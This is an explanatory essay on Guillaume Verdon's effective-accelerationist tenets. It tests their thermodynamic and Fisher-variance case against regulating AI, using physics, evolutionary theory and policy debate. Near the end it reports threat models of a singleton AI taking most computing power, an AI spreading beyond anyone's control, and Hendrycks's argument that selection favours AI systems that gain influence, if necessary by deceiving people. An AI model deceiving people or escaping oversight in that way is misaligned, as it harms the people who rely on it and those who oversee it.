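# Guillaume Verdon's thermodynamic case for variance and against central planning of AI

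## Who Guillaume Verdon is and what the 2022 tenets argue

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological growth, including AI. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter, now X. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who now runs a chip company, runs the best-known e/acc account under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, records interest in e/acc from technology figures including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

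Many people in technology dislike regulation, but Verdon is unusual in basing his case against it on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. He starts from how matter behaves when energy flows through it and concludes that top-down control of AI (what others would call central planning) will fail and that open competition should replace it.

### From quantum computers to thermodynamic ones

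Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University, then worked on quantum fields and black holes at the University of Waterloo. He describes those years most fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023. As a student he hoped to find a few equations that describe the whole universe. He gave that up when he decided that people would understand more by building machines to help them perceive, predict and control the world.

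That took him into quantum machine learning, which trains AI models on quantum computers. These machines exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales, and the hope was that models running on them would represent chemistry or materials better than ordinary software can. At Waterloo he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, a tool for joining quantum programs to ordinary neural networks and training the two together. He then went to Google and to X, the laboratory for speculative projects at Google's parent company, Alphabet. There he led work on quantum deep learning under the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die!*.

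The trouble was noise, because a quantum bit loses its state at the slightest disturbance and engineers need many spare bits to repair the damage. Verdon calls this repair process an "algorithmic fridge" because it pumps disorder out of the machine. After about eight years, he was tired of timelines that were starting to remind him of nuclear fusion's. He had also come to think that he had been studying the wrong scales. Proteins, liquids and living things sit between the quantum and the cosmic, where heat makes everything jiggle and thermodynamics is the theory that applies.

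In 2022, Verdon and Trevor McCourt, a colleague from TensorFlow Quantum, founded Extropic to build computers that use thermal noise. A generative AI model works by drawing samples from a probability distribution. Conventional chips are built to be exact, so they have to calculate their randomness, whereas Extropic's circuits fluctuate on their own, with probabilities set by the designer. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes the company's Z1 chip as silicon running at such low power that it behaves randomly, with adjustable connections between each random bit, or "pbit", and 16 others. Extropic puts the gain in energy efficiency over graphics processors at more than 100 times for a family of models that resemble transformers, the design behind today's language models.

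Extropic had raised about $14 million in seed funding by the time Reason published *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). On 30 July 2026 it announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand production and bring it onshore. Verdon treats the company as an application of his philosophy. AI hardware depends on a few firms (he names Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML), and he told Fridman that he wants to "explode the variance" of ways to build it.

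### The anonymous account and the Forbes article

Verdon opened the Beff Jezos account while he was still at Alphabet, where he could not discuss his projects even with other employees. He says he felt watched and that guarding his speech had begun to narrow his thinking. He chose the name so that anyone trying to trace the account would suspect someone at Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge the ideas without knowing his job or his record. As he tells it, the account was an early example of what became the movement's main theme, that constraint reduces variety and that a system with less variety adapts less well.

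Verdon made the persona deliberately extreme. On Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he explained that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any question tended to split into two opposing camps. AI safety was already one camp in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he set out to create the other. He concedes that the tone of his posts is bad for nuance and says he keeps careful argument for longer formats, so the posts are probably a less reliable guide to what he thinks.

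On 1 December 2023 Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White identifying Verdon as Jezos. The magazine had matched biographical details of the two and compared Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's in live audio chats on X. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver analysed the recordings and confirmed the match. Verdon says the reporters also went through securities filings and his private Facebook account, and that his investors told him about the story after the reporters contacted them. He then confirmed that he was Jezos. According to Studio Dirt, he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". Fortune (2023) noted that Extropic had been operating in stealth, and Verdon says the exposure forced the company to introduce itself too.

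Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest. Pirate Wires, in an openly hostile commentary, reported that Baker-White had settled this with her editors, and asked why a man with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers qualified. Verdon told Fridman that anonymous accounts help keep powerful people in check, and that his had been calling out AI companies whose safety proposals might serve to shut out competitors. Once powerful people know who a critic is, he said, they know where to apply pressure. He argues that if every critic who reaches a certain audience loses anonymity, speech is suppressed.

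### How the tenets came about

E/acc grew out of long group conversations on Twitter's audio service. Verdon and three other pseudonymous authors published a first newsletter in May 2022. In July, he and one of the three, bayeslord, followed it with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the physics. Bayeslord, the movement's co-founder, was still anonymous when Verdon told Fridman that he and bayeslord are different people.

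Verdon wrote the tenets in what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before Extropic took up all his time. He has since called them a manifesto, which makes them sound more finished than they are. The opening line accurately describes them as "quickly put together point-form notes". They consist of some three dozen bullet points, a few footnotes and a closing set of replies to "AGI alarmists" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). The tenets mention results from physics and biology but contain no derivations or equations.

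Two later interviews fill in much of what the notes leave out. The first, episode 407 of Fridman's podcast, came four weeks after the Forbes article. The second is Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, from July 2026, which Hsu recorded for a documentary film. In it Verdon says he wants to formalise the framework in peer-reviewed papers and has teamed up with researchers from the school of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to do so.

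### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

The argument uses three terms from physics, which a cup of coffee can illustrate. As 250 grams of coffee cools from 80 °C to the temperature of a 20 °C kitchen, it gives the room about 63,000 joules of heat. A perfect engine running on the temperature difference could have extracted about 5,700 joules of work. That usable part of the energy is the free energy. No energy disappears as the coffee cools, but once the coffee and the kitchen are at the same temperature, no engine can extract work from them. Dissipation is the turning of usable energy into waste heat.

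Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Molecules can be arranged in far more ways when warmth has spread through a kitchen than when it is concentrated in a cup, so entropy rises as the cup cools. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy tends to rise in an isolated system. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) treats entropy more as a reflection of ignorance than as a fact about the world, with higher entropy meaning that an observer knows less about where each molecule is.

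In surroundings at temperature T, a body with energy U and entropy S can do work only while its free energy, U − TS, can still fall. Verdon's shorthand for free energy on Manifold, "energy minus entropy", leaves out the temperature.

Unlike a cup left to cool, a living body does something like reheating itself. It takes in free energy as food, uses it to keep its structure intact, and gives off heat. Verdon often points out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass.

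### The argument in six steps

Verdon and bayeslord do not number their argument, and they circle back more than once. Put in order, it runs like this.

1. **Physics favours matter that captures and dissipates more free energy.** "Favours" means "makes more probable". The authors take the idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation, and they put it strongly: the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Verdon does not think this fixes any particular future. He described it to Fridman as "a statistical statement about the future".

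2. **Life, intelligence, firms and markets are cases of this.** More organisms burn more free energy, so in the 2022 tenets replication follows from step 1, and evolution is a special case of it. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. The authors then move up to "meta-organisms", their word for groups that act as a unit, such as companies and states. Under capitalism these compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The authors conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, a view they credit in a footnote to the philosopher Nick Land.

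3. **What the process favours is worth furthering.** Here the argument turns from description to advice. E/acc aims, in the authors' phrase, to follow the "will of the universe". Verdon gave Fridman the plain version: adaptation produced us, "that process is good and we should keep it going". He measures progress by the energy a civilisation harnesses (the Kardashev scale), which he considers harder to game than the pleasure and suffering that he takes effective altruists to be counting. The measure does not single out human beings, and the tenets profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Verdon also has a more prudential version, "accelerate or die", on which those who decline to grow lose out to those who do.

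4. **Systems adapt faster when they keep variance.** Variance is the spread of a quantity across a population. Verdon stretches the word to cover diversity of ideas, companies, designs, cultures and even governments. The formal support is a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that links the speed of adaptation to variance in fitness. On Manifold he put the point in terms from computer science, as a trade-off between exploiting what already works and exploring for something better. A free market has "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", and some of them come across things that no plan would have included.

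5. **Top-down control suppresses variance, and it cannot predict or correct what it governs.** Planners reduce variety, the authors write, because a more uniform society is easier to steer. They add that societies are chaotic, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. A controlled system may do well for a while. On "sufficiently long timescales", they say, an adaptive one overtakes it.

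6. **AI should therefore be left to open competition.** In the tenets this is mostly a warning that over-regulation slows progress, along with advice to let the free market find the uses of a new technology. The interviews are more specific. Verdon wants open-source models to stay close behind the leading companies, so that no firm or state gains a decisive lead. The outcome he fears most is a singleton, a single AI with no effective rival, in the hands of a government or a company allied with one. He also wants a "Second Amendment" for AI, a right of individuals to own computing power, by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

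Verdon's idea of open competition still includes rules. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expects that liability will make customers choose reliable products, and that auditing firms will appear because buyers will want proof of reliability.

His position has also changed since 2022. In the 2026 Manifold recording he told John Greer, Hsu's collaborator on the documentary, that he used to favour "pure decentralization" and now thinks a balance with some central control is important. He reasons that because so little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should exert only a little control. His example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which he describes as making one choice and leaving the rest to companies. He allows that AI might one day need some regulation of that kind, but he wants none for now, at least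 until people understand how the technology works.

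## Dissipative adaptation: does physics favour growth?

The tenets' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" energy-capturing futures goes back to a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside force does work on it. Take any path the system could follow, atom by atom, and then the same path in reverse, like a film running backwards. Crooks's relation gives the odds of the first against the second:

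P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat the system gives off along the forward path, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Q/T is the entropy the surroundings gain, so the odds grow exponentially with the entropy produced. A molecular event that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

For objects large enough to see, the odds against reversal are enormous. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, dr_s's critique of e/acc's physics on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a billiard table. A 170-gram ball that rolls to a stop from two metres per second leaves 0.34 joules of heat in the cloth. The exponent is then about 8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody will ever see that heat set the ball rolling again.

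The word "exponentially" has a respectable source in Crooks's relation, but that relation compares a process with its own reverse, while Verdon and bayeslord need to compare two different futures.

### Four terms, of which dissipation is one

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, worked out that comparison. They assume a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays constant. They also assume an outside drive, such as light or shaking, that does work on the particles. The particles start in condition I and may end up in II or III. Write Crooks's relation for each journey, average over all the microscopic paths that would look alike to an observer, and divide one result by the other. This gives the odds of II against III, but the chances of the two return journeys remain in the formula.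 If the drive also lasts long enough for the particles to lose all memory of their starting arrangement, the result is a sum of four differences between II and III:

ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = ΔC + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

- **C, closeness to equilibrium.** Left alone at the bath's temperature, the particles would settle into a known spread over their possible arrangements, the Boltzmann distribution. C is zero for an outcome that matches this spread and negative for any other, so this term favours the outcome nearer to equilibrium.
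- **R, ease of reversal.** This is the logarithm of the chance of going back to I in the same time. It seems odd that an easy return should make an outcome likelier, but a low barrier speeds travel in both directions. R is roughly a measure of how accessible an outcome is.
- **Ψ, average dissipation.** This is the work that the drive puts in, less whatever the particles store as free energy, in units of kT. The tenets rest on this term.
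- **Φ, fluctuations in dissipation.** Φ is never negative, and it grows as the amount dissipated varies more from one run to the next. Because the formula subtracts it, unreliable dissipation counts for less.

High dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely when the other three terms are equal. But if II involves 10 kT more dissipation than III and lies behind higher barriers that lower R by 12, then III is e², or about seven, times as likely as II.

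The fourth term is important for an argument about civilisations. Once a system has settled into a steady state, Φ equals Ψ however much energy flows through it, so continually cycling energy does not make the system more probable.

Perunov and colleagues describe a case in which dissipation decides the outcome. A particle sits in the middle one of three wells in a row. An external drive raises and lowers the left-hand well and the barrier in front of it together, so the barrier is lowest when the well is deepest. The particle mostly jumps left then, and gives off heat as it drops. With barriers of 10 kT, a leftward jump when the barrier is lowest is about 150 times as likely as a rightward one, which gives off no heat. Perunov and colleagues deliberately designed the drive so that the particle could return to the middle equally easily from either side. They warn that a general rule of probability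 flowing towards more dissipation is "too simple to be true".

Their second example is closer to the tenets' step from thermodynamics to life. Two populations of self-copying particles grow side by side, one faster than the other. Among outcomes with the same chance of reversal, the most likely is the one in which the fast copiers have taken over, and it has also produced the most entropy. Thermodynamics therefore favours the faster replicator in this example, but they assume the growth rates rather than derive them, and they concede that those rates alone are enough to predict the winner. For the values they plot, the fast type copies itself at twice the rate of the slow one but produces less than 1 per cent more entropy per copy.

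The 2022 tenets drop the condition "other things being equal" and turn a statement about how matter reached its present state into one about what it will do next. England's theory concerns the history of dissipation on the way to an outcome. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that resonates with a song, absorbs energy until it shatters, and leaves shards that no longer resonate well. Dissipative adaptation can therefore produce broken glass as well as matter that is better at capturing energy.

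England's group had been bolder in the preprint of the same paper, where Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) argued for "a general tendency" of driven matter to organise itself through reliable dissipation. In the published abstract, they wrote of a "possible analogy" with evolution. England was cautious even between the two versions. In a 2015 article, quoted by a commenter under dr_s's post, he wrote that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". The published paper's examples of self-organisation include sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes, but no economies.

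### Simulations, and two published criticisms

England's group has tested the idea in simulations. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that jostle at random and react with one another while a periodic force shakes them. Over time the mixture came to resonate at the shaking frequency. The resonant structures absorbed more work, which was key to their stability. Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks*, simulated a randomly connected chemical network in which only rare combinations of concentrations could tap a strong source of energy. In the long run the network tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of forcing from that source.

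These results are good evidence that matter can adapt to an energy source without genes or natural selection, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because Horowitz and England designed an environment with a hidden energy source that the chemicals could adapt to.

Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, challenged the wider belief that life works better the more it dissipates, and cited England's papers among the work that had encouraged a focus on entropy production. They modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through cells, using the molecule ATP as fuel. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, roughly the range in living cells, efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell, although dissipation kept rising. In a model of a daily biological clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate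 rate of dissipation. These results count against using dissipation to measure how well a living thing works. They do not show that heavy dissipators are improbable, because a motor can waste fuel and still be common.

Baiesi and Maes also explain why thermodynamics leaves so much open. They split the rate of any jump between two states, x and y, into two factors:

rate(x→y) = ψ exp(s/2)  and  rate(y→x) = ψ exp(−s/2)

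The entropy produced by the jump is s (in units of k), and ψ describes how wide or accessible the channel between the states is. Dividing one rate by the other cancels ψ and leaves Crooks's exponential. Thermodynamics fixes that ratio but not ψ, so it doesn't determine whether the jump takes a microsecond or a million years. The paper in a library would release a great deal of heat if it combined with the oxygen around it, yet books last for centuries unless something ignites them.

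A link between dissipation and growth rates would bear directly on a movement concerned with speed, and England once seemed to have found one. In a 2013 paper, he derived ln(g/δ) as a lower limit on the entropy a replicator produces when it copies itself, where g is its growth rate and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into its original ingredients. Physicists usually took this as a universal law tying dissipation to growth and decay, but *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that no such law can exist. For a population of n replicators, the limit becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. Because it has to hold for every n, each copy would have to produce infinite entropy.

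Kolchinsky argues that the mistake is to assume a replicator can have both a fixed growth rate and a fixed rate of turning back into its ingredients. Real bacteria die and decay into something else, and no general law connects the speed of this separate process to the energy that growth requires. Kolchinsky uses the same physical framework as England and does not dispute it. His objection does not apply to the 2016 replicator model, in which copies disappear through the reverse of copying instead.

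### A tree, two planets and a black hole

dr_s can find no mistake in England's derivation and asks instead what anyone could predict with it. Imagine a tree and the soil around its roots behind a barrier that lets only radiation through. Sunlight is the drive and the surroundings, at about 20 °C, are the heat bath, so England's assumptions hold. The tree turns some of the light into sugar, slowly burns the sugar, and in the end gives off all the incoming energy as heat. Bare soil does this in one step. A square metre that absorbs 1,000 watts and releases them at 20 °C gives its surroundings about 3.4 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, with or without a tree. (The soil in the example is dark. Pale sand reflects more light than a forest, so plants could raise a desert's dissipation, but so could black paint.)

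Since dissipation is about equal, the outcome depends on the other terms, which dr_s thinks favour a seed rotting into soil over growing into a tree. Rotted wood is closer to equilibrium than living wood. A seed's rotting would also be easier to reverse than its growth into a tree, though neither reversal is likely.

The same holds for planets. Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat to space, and life adds some intermediate steps. Burning fossil fuel only releases energy that organisms stored long ago. dr_s allows that nuclear fission is a real addition, but it began in the 1940s and cannot explain how complex life arose. Mercury receives 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per unit of surface as Earth, and its radius is 0.38 of Earth's, so its total intake is about 0.7 to 1.5 times Earth's. Yet it has no life. The difference lies in temperature and chemistry, which England's equation includes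 in terms that nobody can calculate for a whole planet. A scientist would therefore still have to study another planet's chemistry to find out whether it could support life.

The tenets, however, are about the universe, and one of England's assumptions is that something outside the system does work on it. As far as anyone knows, nothing does work on the universe from outside. Its free energy is running down, and ordinary thermodynamics describes that well enough. Verdon could restate the claim for parts of the universe that do have an outside drive, such as planets near stars, but Mercury has such a drive and no known life.

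dr_s then asks what maximising entropy would involve. In a published inventory of the entropy in the observable universe, the cosmic event horizon (the boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us) comes first. Supermassive black holes are 19 orders of magnitude below it and stars 44 below. To match even the stars, *E. coli* bacteria would have to double 223 times, by which point the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

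Black holes produce so much entropy because their entropy grows with the square of their mass. A kilogram of any matter falling into a black hole of ten solar masses adds about 10⁴⁸ k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Burning a kilogram of sugar at room temperature adds about 4 × 10²⁷ k. If more entropy made a future better, it would be better to drop a biosphere into a black hole than to preserve it.

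This last example doesn't undermine England's theory, which takes account of what a system can actually reach, and no likely path leads from a pond to a black hole. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a goal from the physics. Verdon can reply that he values energy that a civilisation harnesses, and a black hole harnesses nothing. That distinction is sensible, but it comes from Verdon and not from England's equation, in which Ψ counts dissipated work regardless of what the work was used for.

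### Energy use as a measure of progress

Verdon measures growth on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it near 0.73, and each further tenth of a point requires ten times as much power.

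Verdon has a point when he calls this harder to game than pleasure. No meter measures pleasure, and a drug can produce it without any achievement, whereas it is difficult to fake a gigawatt of power.

But even if energy use is hard to fake, a country could raise it for no good reason, for example by heating its streets, and still climb the Kardashev scale. One commenter under dr_s's post compares the measure to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. The measure also fits Extropic's own product awkwardly, since the company promotes it as doing the same computation with less than a hundredth of the energy. That saving counts as progress on the Kardashev scale only if people use the spare energy for something else. They may well do so, just as more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Even then, most people would say the gain came from what the engines did,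 not from the extra coal burned.

### Why follow the "will of the universe"?

The 2022 tenets put "will of the universe" in quotation marks and explain it as a thermodynamic bias rather than a literal wish, but they still recommend going along with it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts about what happens cannot establish what ought to happen without some value as a premise. A reader made the same point in the comments under the tenets, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the ecosystem, and who then lectures her family on soil chemistry.

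Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which nobody can opt out of. But people can't use a law that every action obeys to choose between actions. Gravity acts on a pilot in flight and on a person falling off a cliff, and a country that licenses AI models complies with the second law as fully as one that does not. dr_s uses gravity for the opposite purpose. A person thrown from an aeroplane has no choice about falling. If the thermodynamic trend were just as irresistible, it would not need a movement to help it along, and if people can choose whether to follow it, it cannot be very strong.

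Verdon replies that the trend is only statistical, so people can shift the odds. This answers the charge that e/acc is pointless, but it also means that shifting the odds towards more growth needs a justification that physics cannot provide. The reason Verdon gave Fridman, that the process produced us and is good, is a value judgement. Many people will share it up to a point, but it does not follow that whatever the process produces next will also be good.

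The tenets do offer some reassurance about that, claiming that "zombie" AI, meaning intelligence without consciousness, would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against the conscious kind. None of England's four terms refers to consciousness, and the tenets contain no other argument for the claim. dr_s points out that the best possible replicator might be a mindless machine for making paperclips. For anyone who values the process because it led to conscious beings, the claim about zombie AI is the one that most needs support.

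Verdon also replies that belief in a future makes it more likely. Accelerationists call this hyperstition, a word from Nick Land's circle in the 1990s for fictions that make themselves real. The effect exists, as when Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling became a target that chipmakers planned around. Investors who expect a technology to succeed will also fund attempts to build it. But belief works just as well for other futures, including one in which governments agree to slow AI down, so hyperstition gives people a reason to promote a future only if they already want it. It also makes e/acc's predictions harder to trust, because someone who thinks optimism brings about good outcomes has a motive to sound optimistic whatever the evidence.

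## Variance and selection: does competition find better AI?

If people cannot learn from physics which futures to want, the case for leaving AI to the market depends heavily on step 4, the claim that variance makes a system adapt faster. Verdon and bayeslord base this claim on Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem. They write in the 2022 tenets that average fitness in any collection of organisms changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability".

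### Fisher's theorem

Fisher himself claimed only that the rise in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. If each gene is scored by its average effect on reproduction, and the scores are added up for each animal, this variance is the spread of those totals across the population. It leaves out differences that come from luck or from particular combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the result by holding each gene's average effect fixed while selection changes how common the gene is.

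The tenets leave out the words "additive genetic" and "due to natural selection". Firms have no genes, but they too can pass on only what others can copy, so if a bakery grows because its rival burned down, other bakeries can learn nothing from its growth.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a version without genes, which suits firms better. If each type grows at its own constant rate, the mean growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing 1 per cent a year and half of firms growing 3 per cent. The mean is 2 per cent and every firm is 1 percentage point, or 0.01, away from it, so the variance is 0.01², or 0.0001. The mean growth rate starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the growth rates are 0 and 4 per cent instead, the gap between them doubles while the mean stays at 2 per cent.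 The variance is then 0.0004, so the mean initially rises four times as fast, by 0.04 points a year.

No firm improves in this example. The mean rises only because the faster firms make up a growing share of the economy, which also reduces the variance. After about 110 years the 3 per cent firms have 90 per cent of the economy, and the yearly rise has slowed from 0.01 percentage points to 0.0036. After about 230 years they have 99 per cent, and the mean, which can never pass 3 per cent, has almost stopped rising.

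More variance does mean faster adaptation, as Verdon says, but selection uses up variance, which then has to be replaced by mutation in nature or by invention and new firms in an economy. Verdon's picture of many people wandering through a landscape of ideas is an argument about invention. It may well be right, but it doesn't follow from Fisher's theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that governments always reduce variance, and a competition authority adds variance from the top down when it breaks up a monopoly.

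### When competition lowers the average

Fisher wanted his theorem to isolate selection as a force, much as a physicist isolates gravity from friction. For decades biologists took it to mean that average fitness never falls, and several of them then showed that it can. Fisher himself complained in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. According to Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 cleared up the confusion by showing that Fisher never meant to describe a population's long-run path, though both disputed the way he isolated selection.

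The whole change in mean fitness has two parts:

d(mean f)/dt = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ dfᵢ/dt

Here fᵢ is the growth rate of type i and pᵢ is its share of the population. The sum covers everything that changes a type's growth rate over time. It was zero in the example above because the growth rates were constant. Fisher knew that growth rates usually change. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, notes that Fisher placed the theorem inside a larger model with terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding.

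That sum can easily outweigh the variance. In a hypothetical industry, careless AI firms skip some of their testing and always grow 2 points faster than careful ones. But their accidents damage trust in every firm, so all firms grow more slowly as the careless ones gain market share. The industry grows 3 per cent a year with only careful firms and 1 per cent with only careless ones. When each group has half the market, the variance is again 0.0001, so selection adds 0.01 points a year to the mean, while the loss of trust subtracts 0.02. Average growth therefore falls by 0.01 points a year, even though the careless firms are still gaining market share.

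Baez concludes that variance in fitness may not cause progress "but it does cause change". He proves a more general theorem that the variance equals the square of the speed at which the mix of types is changing, whatever happens to the mean. Even when mean fitness rises, the result can be worse for people, because fitness is only a growth rate. Bacteria that resist antibiotics are fitter than bacteria that don't, but the infections they cause are harder to treat.

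Fisher's theorem is also hard to apply to AI that helps design its own successors. It needs offspring that closely resemble their parents, and an AI could design something quite unlike itself in a single generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a branching tree of programs. The programs determine what their successors look like, while people decide each program's fitness, defined as the computing power it gets. In general, mean fitness in this model need not rise, and it can even fall to zero.

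Harris finds conditions under which competition works as Verdon hopes. If fitness has a ceiling, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that then only makes further copies, mean fitness approaches the highest level any reachable program can attain. But this only shows that the process finds whatever people reward with computing power.

### Independent bets and shared ones

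Verdon told Fridman that under capitalism "we're always hedging our bets at every level". Hedging works when the bets fail independently. For example, a gamble that multiplies a firm's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 each period, with equal odds, has an average multiplier of 1.05. If a very large number of firms take the gamble independently and pool their results each period, their total wealth grows by about 5 per cent a period and reaches about 130 times the starting amount after 100 periods.

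Suppose instead that a single coin toss decides each period's result for everyone. The odds in any one period are the same as before. Over a typical run, good and bad periods are about equally common, and each pair of them multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Wealth therefore falls by about 5 per cent a period, leaving half of one per cent of the original after 100 periods. Harris's measure of a lineage's long-run success works the same way. It multiplies together the ordinary average fitness of each generation, so one very bad generation does lasting damage.

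The strength of Verdon's case for variance depends on who suffers when a design fails. If Extropic's chips disappoint, its investors lose their money and other chip designs carry on. His argument is strongest here, because trying many designs does little harm and reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. But an AI that helped someone release a pathogen, or that spread across the internet beyond anyone's control, would expose everyone to the same risk, regardless of who built it.

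More developers then make things worse. If ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster that hits everyone, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 per cent. For failures that stay inside the laboratory, the same ten would give excellent protection, since they would almost never all fail at once. (They would be less independent than that in practice, because AI companies use similar methods and often the same chips.)

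This argument favours running fewer experiments whose failures can spread, however many firms there are. It doesn't favour the monopoly Verdon fears, because a singleton would also be a very large shared gamble.

### Could one AI take nearly everything?

In July 2026 Verdon argued about singletons on X with roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes roon as an "extremely-unofficial company representative". Verdon claimed that physics makes a singleton AI far from optimal. Roon replied that one superior replicator could take nearly everything. Verdon answered that a system with low diversity overfits to a changing environment. (In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new.)

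To derive his first claim from physics, Verdon needs a definition of "optimal" and a reason to expect the optimal arrangement to win. Dissipative adaptation provides neither, since nothing in England's equation depends on the number of agents. Fisher's theorem is a bigger problem for his claim, because if growth rates are constant and nothing new appears, selection eliminates every type except the fittest.

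Roon's claim holds if the superior replicator keeps its lead. Harris proves that if one group of programs has a higher long-run growth rate than all the rest, even by a small margin, its share of the population approaches 100 per cent. For example, an AI that starts with 1 per cent of the world's computing power and grows 10 per cent a month while its rivals grow 5 per cent would pass 99 per cent after about 198 months, or sixteen and a half years.

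Over sixteen years, however, rivals could copy the design, or a government could cut off its electricity. Harris's model leaves out any reaction by AIs to one another or to what people do. In nature, predators, parasites and differences in habitat usually stop one species from taking over. But all known life descends from a single ancestral population, which suggests that one lineage can displace its rivals and then become diverse itself.

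Verdon's point about overfitting has good support. Many of Ireland's poor relied on one variety of potato, the Lumper, because it produced large harvests on bad soil. When blight arrived in 1845, it destroyed the crop, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. Harris describes a related effect called "survival of the flattest". When offspring vary a lot, a type whose variants are all moderately fit can beat a fitter type whose variants mostly fail. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

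Verdon still needs to explain why a singleton could not keep variety inside itself. He told Fridman that a company may have two units compete on similar technology and then prune the weaker one. An AI that controlled most of the world's computers could do that too. Timing is also a problem for his argument, because the Lumper spread despite its weakness, which became obvious only when the environment changed. If an AI took over and failed thirty years later, Verdon would have been right about low diversity, but the AI would already have displaced people.

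### What do customers select for?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also regards AI development as an evolutionary process, and he thinks it could end in human extinction. He argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will operate on AI systems as it does on animals, because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He also argued that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI and check it less will tend to outcompete those that hold back. The systems that spread would then be those best at gaining resources and influence, if necessary by deceiving people.

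When Fridman put this to Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon accepted the premise but denied the conclusion. He said people run the AI models that are useful to them, so the market already selects for useful models, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI on its own would beat people working with AI. Fridman read out proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including one that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon called a fixed share arbitrary. He thought firms would spend whatever reliability required, because liability would make their customers insist on it.

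This argument is serious and probably correct for ordinary faults. A business that uses AI to answer its customers will notice if the system keeps promising refunds that don't exist. Fridman objected that markets lack perfect information and contain people who manipulate them. Verdon answered that these problems are why freedom of speech and information matter.

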